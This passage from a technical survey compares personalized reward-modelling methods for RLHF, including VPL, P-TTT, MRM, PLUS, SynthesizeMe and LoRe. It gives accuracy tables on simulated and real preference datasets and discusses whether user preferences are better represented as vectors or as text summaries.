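On UF-P-2, including the comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% with Qwen and from 50% to 99.8% with Llama, but the two models scored 53% and 52% on new targets. They had memorized which context went with which label, the shortcut that Poddar and colleagues tried to block by repeating each target with several contexts.

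The training data probably encouraged this. Wang and colleagues' UF-P-2 has 7,516 training samples for two users, or 3,758 per user. The dataset has only about 4,000 disputed pairs, so each target probably appeared once per user, with one context. The failure may be due as much to this lack of repeated targets as to in-context learning. Telling Qwen explicitly to attend to the labels didn't fix it, and the share of changed predictions on UF-P-4 fell from 21% to 8%.

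Larger models can benefit from examples in the prompt. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 57.8% of PRISM choices with selected examples and 54.4% without them. On Chatbot Arena, the examples raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%. The model had not been fine-tuned on either dataset, so it had no training contexts to memorize.

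### Updating the model on the user's answers

Wang and colleagues designed Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT) to write the labels into the model's weights. They pick one weight matrix $W$ in every sixth layer and process each of the user's comparisons in three steps:

1. Run the language model on both responses and record the vector that enters $W$ at the last token, $k^+$ for the chosen response and $k^-$ for the rejected one.
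2. Take a vector $v$ derived from the weights of the layer that computes the reward. It is the same for all users.
3. Update the matrix to $W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The model then scores target responses with the updated matrices, which it applies only at the last token. The update has a simple formula, so it needs no backpropagation. The rest of the network learns to produce useful vectors during earlier training on many users.

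The effect is easiest to see with one updated layer and with $v$ equal to the reward layer's weights. For a target response whose vector is $k$, the reward changes by

$$\eta\,\|v\|^2 \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-) \cdot k.$$

A response's score rises if it resembles what the user chose before and falls if it resembles what the user rejected. Contradictory answers to the same question cancel. Reversing every label exactly reverses the sign of the score change, which is the mirror symmetry that SPL has to learn. For a linear reward, one gradient step from zero would give the same formula up to a constant factor, so P-TTT is closely related to MRM.

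Because the change is a sum, a hundred consistent answers have a hundred times the effect of one. For a user with a long history, personal taste could outweigh the model's general judgment of quality. Wang and colleagues used four comparisons per user, too few to show this.

The table gives their test accuracies with Qwen2.5-0.5B, in percent.

| Approach | PersonalLLM | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
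| Single reward (BTL) | 48.8 | 49.9 | 58.4 |
| VPL | 50.1 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| SPL | 50.2 | 52.7 | 58.8 |
| PLUS | 50.7 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 51.1 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| MRM | 58.2 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| P-TTT | 61.3 | 75.4 | 64.0 |

P-TTT clearly uses the labels, since 78% of its predictions changed when Wang and colleagues repeated the swapping test. MRM's score on UF-P-2 shows that it can also personalize, regardless of its result on PRISM.

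VPL's 50% on UF-P-2 is harder to interpret, because Poddar and colleagues reported 75% on a similarly filtered dataset. Wang and colleagues used the original code and followed the published tuning advice. But if each target had only one context, Wang and colleagues' data lacked the repeats that Poddar and colleagues considered essential. That would hurt VPL more than MRM, which can't memorize many contexts because it can change only a few weights per user.

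P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the model with comparisons in its prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model for each user. All the users in these tests were simulated, so P-TTT's advantage with real people is unknown.

### A written description of the user

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replace the latent vector with a short text. Two of VPL's designers, Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques, were on the team. The method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), trains two language models in alternation:

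1. A summarizer reads a user's past conversations or comparisons and writes a summary.
2. A reward model reads the summary with each of two target responses and predicts the user's choice.
3. The summarizer earns a reward equal to the log-probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice, and PPO makes successful summaries more likely.
4. The reward model then trains on the new summaries in the usual way.

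The prediction loss is VPL's loss with a KL weight of zero and text in place of $z$. Gradients can't flow through a choice of words as they do through a Gaussian sample, so the summarizer has to be trained with reinforcement learning.

Training matters because an untrained summarizer tends to describe what a user talked about instead of what they like in a response. Nam and colleagues found that even GPT-4's summaries often missed details needed to predict choices. PLUS can write a new summary when a user gives more answers, but a short text can hold only a limited amount of information.

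SynthesizeMe writes its description without training a model. It builds a prompt for each user as follows:

1. A language model guesses which response the user preferred in past comparisons and explains why. SynthesizeMe keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses.
2. It repeats this ten times with random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some held-back choices by the same user.
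3. The model writes a persona, a description of the user, from these explanations.
4. With the persona in the prompt, ten more trials select the most useful past comparisons as examples.

Someone may have picked a response for its opinion, its length or its tone, and testing explanations on held-back choices helps address this ambiguity. But with ten comparisons, the held-back set may contain only two or three choices, so a wrong explanation can easily pass the test. The trials for ten comparisons can also take up to about 200 model calls, and the procedure is slow enough that Cai and colleagues evaluated it on only a quarter of each user's test pairs.

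### Accuracy on real people's choices

Several teams have compared these methods on real people's labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for new users. "Single reward" is a BTL model trained on everyone's labels. The last column gives the results of MRM for Cai and colleagues, and of a fine-tuned reward model with personas and examples for *SynthesizeMe!*. The TLDR rows use 150 labels from each training user.

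| Dataset and source | New users | Single reward | VPL | LoRe | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 643 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | About 640 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| PRISM, *SynthesizeMe!* | 378 | 64.3 | 58.2 | – | 62.7 |
| TLDR, Bose and colleagues | 20 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 | – |
| TLDR, Cai and colleagues | 20 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
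| Chatbot Arena, *SynthesizeMe!* | 89 | 68.3 | 54.9 | – | 69.7 |

VPL scores below the single reward in every row, as it did in Lee and colleagues' tests. It did score higher once, with 62.1% against 60.0% for new users, when Bose and colleagues trained on 100 TLDR labels per user instead of 150.

LoRe's 71.0% on PRISM is the only large gain, and two reruns did not reproduce it. In the original test, LoRe beat the single reward by ten points, even though new users supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. It scored 63.1% in Cai and colleagues' rerun and 59.7% in Lee and colleagues', both slightly below the single reward. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues each averaged 20 random splits, with standard deviations of about one point, so chance does not explain the difference between their results. The cause may be how each team built its pairs or trained the models.

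MRM's advantage is small and depends partly on which results one uses. Cai and colleagues' best results, 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on TLDR, use embeddings from a newer reward model than most of the baselines do. With the older embeddings, which the table uses for MRM as well, MRM leads the single reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on TLDR.

Some of these tests are fairer to VPL than others. Bose and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues, ran it on fixed embeddings, whereas the original also adapts the language model that embeds the target responses. *SynthesizeMe!* keeps that step. It extends Poddar and colleagues' implementation and tunes the context size and embedding extraction method on separate validation users.

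But that version had only 23 training users on Chatbot Arena and 280 on PRISM. The single reward model trained on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 and 43,500 examples, including other comparisons by the test users. VPL's 13-point deficit on Chatbot Arena is therefore probably due more to the amount of data than to the latent.

Overfitting to known users is another problem. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM test, VPL scored 64.6% for training users and 58.2% for new ones. The single reward, which has no information about individual users, also lost three points, so about half of VPL's drop may come from differences between the two groups' data. Cai and colleagues found almost no drop for VPL.

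The teams' results also differ on how accuracy changes as a user answers more comparisons. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's accuracy barely changed because its latent hardly moved, while LoRe's rose steadily. In Cai and colleagues' tests, all methods improved, VPL did well throughout, and LoRe gained noticeably only once it had more examples. Their result fits the usual pattern, in which knowledge from other users helps most at the start and a separate fit catches up later. For SynthesizeMe with the 70B model, each extra comparison between 2 and 15 added about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena.

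### Why the gains shrink with real people

On UF-P-2, knowing a user's type can raise accuracy from 50% to about 77%. Real data reduce this 27-point gain in several ways, and the reductions multiply together.

UF-P-2 contains only pairs on which the types disagree. If the types disagreed on one pair in ten, knowing a user's type would help only on that tenth, and the overall gain would be 2.7 points. If a few answers also identified the type correctly only 70% of the time, accuracy on disputed pairs would be $0.7 \times 0.77 + 0.3 \times 0.23 = 0.61$, and the gain would fall to 1.1 points. If people were also less consistent, so that even a model that knew the type was right only 65% of the time on disputed pairs, the gain would be 0.6 points, roughly what MRM achieved on PRISM. These inputs are invented, but none is extreme.

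TLDR's evaluators had a reason to agree, because *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked them all to apply the same standard and select the best summary of each post. Many of their disagreements may therefore be mistakes or close calls rather than differences in taste. TLDR has plenty of labels, about 4,000 per person, but the experiments train on only 20 people.

PRISM includes many people but has little data from each. Participants had at most six conversations, and several comparisons often come from the same conversation. In the *SynthesizeMe!* benchmark, the median PRISM user has only five conversations. If all of a user's comparisons on immigration favor one response style, it is hard to infer whether that preference extends to recipes.

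Filtering for disputed pairs does not solve these problems. The *SynthesizeMe!* benchmark keeps only questions that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalization and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. Such pairs may divide people with different tastes, but they may also be hard for everyone to choose between.

### One vector or a text

Nam and colleagues argue that compressing rich text into a vector can lose information and that language models reason better with words. Wang and colleagues add that a model trained mostly on text may not use a vector well.

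The claim about lost information is weak when the input is a few labels. Eight answers carry at most eight bits, and a vector of 1,024 numbers can hold far more. P-TTT also represents each user by vectors. Since $v$ is the same for everyone, its update adds only the sum of the differences $k^+ - k^-$ to a layer. P-TTT scored 75% on UF-P-2 with this representation, while PLUS scored 52% with written summaries. How a model computes and uses the vector seems to matter more than the vector's capacity.

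The argument for text summaries is stronger when the input contains more than labels. A conversation may reveal that the user is a nurse or hates jargon, and a summary can pass this on in words the reward model can already process. Text can also describe tastes that no training user had. Nam and colleagues tested this with a version of Pets in which training users prefer cats or dogs and test users prefer rabbits or birds. A summarizer can write "prefers rabbits", but nothing in VPL's training leads it to reserve a region of latent space for those users.

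Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved on the BTL model's accuracy by 11% to 77% on Pets and UltraFeedback. These datasets consist largely of comparisons on which users disagree, so the BTL model's accuracy is near 50% and leaves much room for improvement. They also report a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalized reward model for new users and topics. In another test, they trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM users and gave its summaries to GPT-4o. The resulting responses won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. VPL's latent cannot personalize GPT-4o this way, because only the networks trained with it can use it.

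A user can read and correct a summary, which helps transparency, but the summary may still be wrong or generic. *SynthesizeMe!* used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether personas matched what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own user 56% of the time and a random user about 47% of the time.

The vector is compact and fast to compute, and it can represent preferences that people can't put into words. An encoder trained with a suitable KL term also outputs a variance, which a system can use to choose the next question. A summarizer could indicate uncertainty by writing several different summaries, but each would require generating more text and running the reward model again on every response.

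Neither representation has yet improved much on a well-trained single reward for real people. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to a fine-tuned reward model changed its accuracy on PRISM by −1.2 to +0.5 points, depending on the language model, all within the margin of error.
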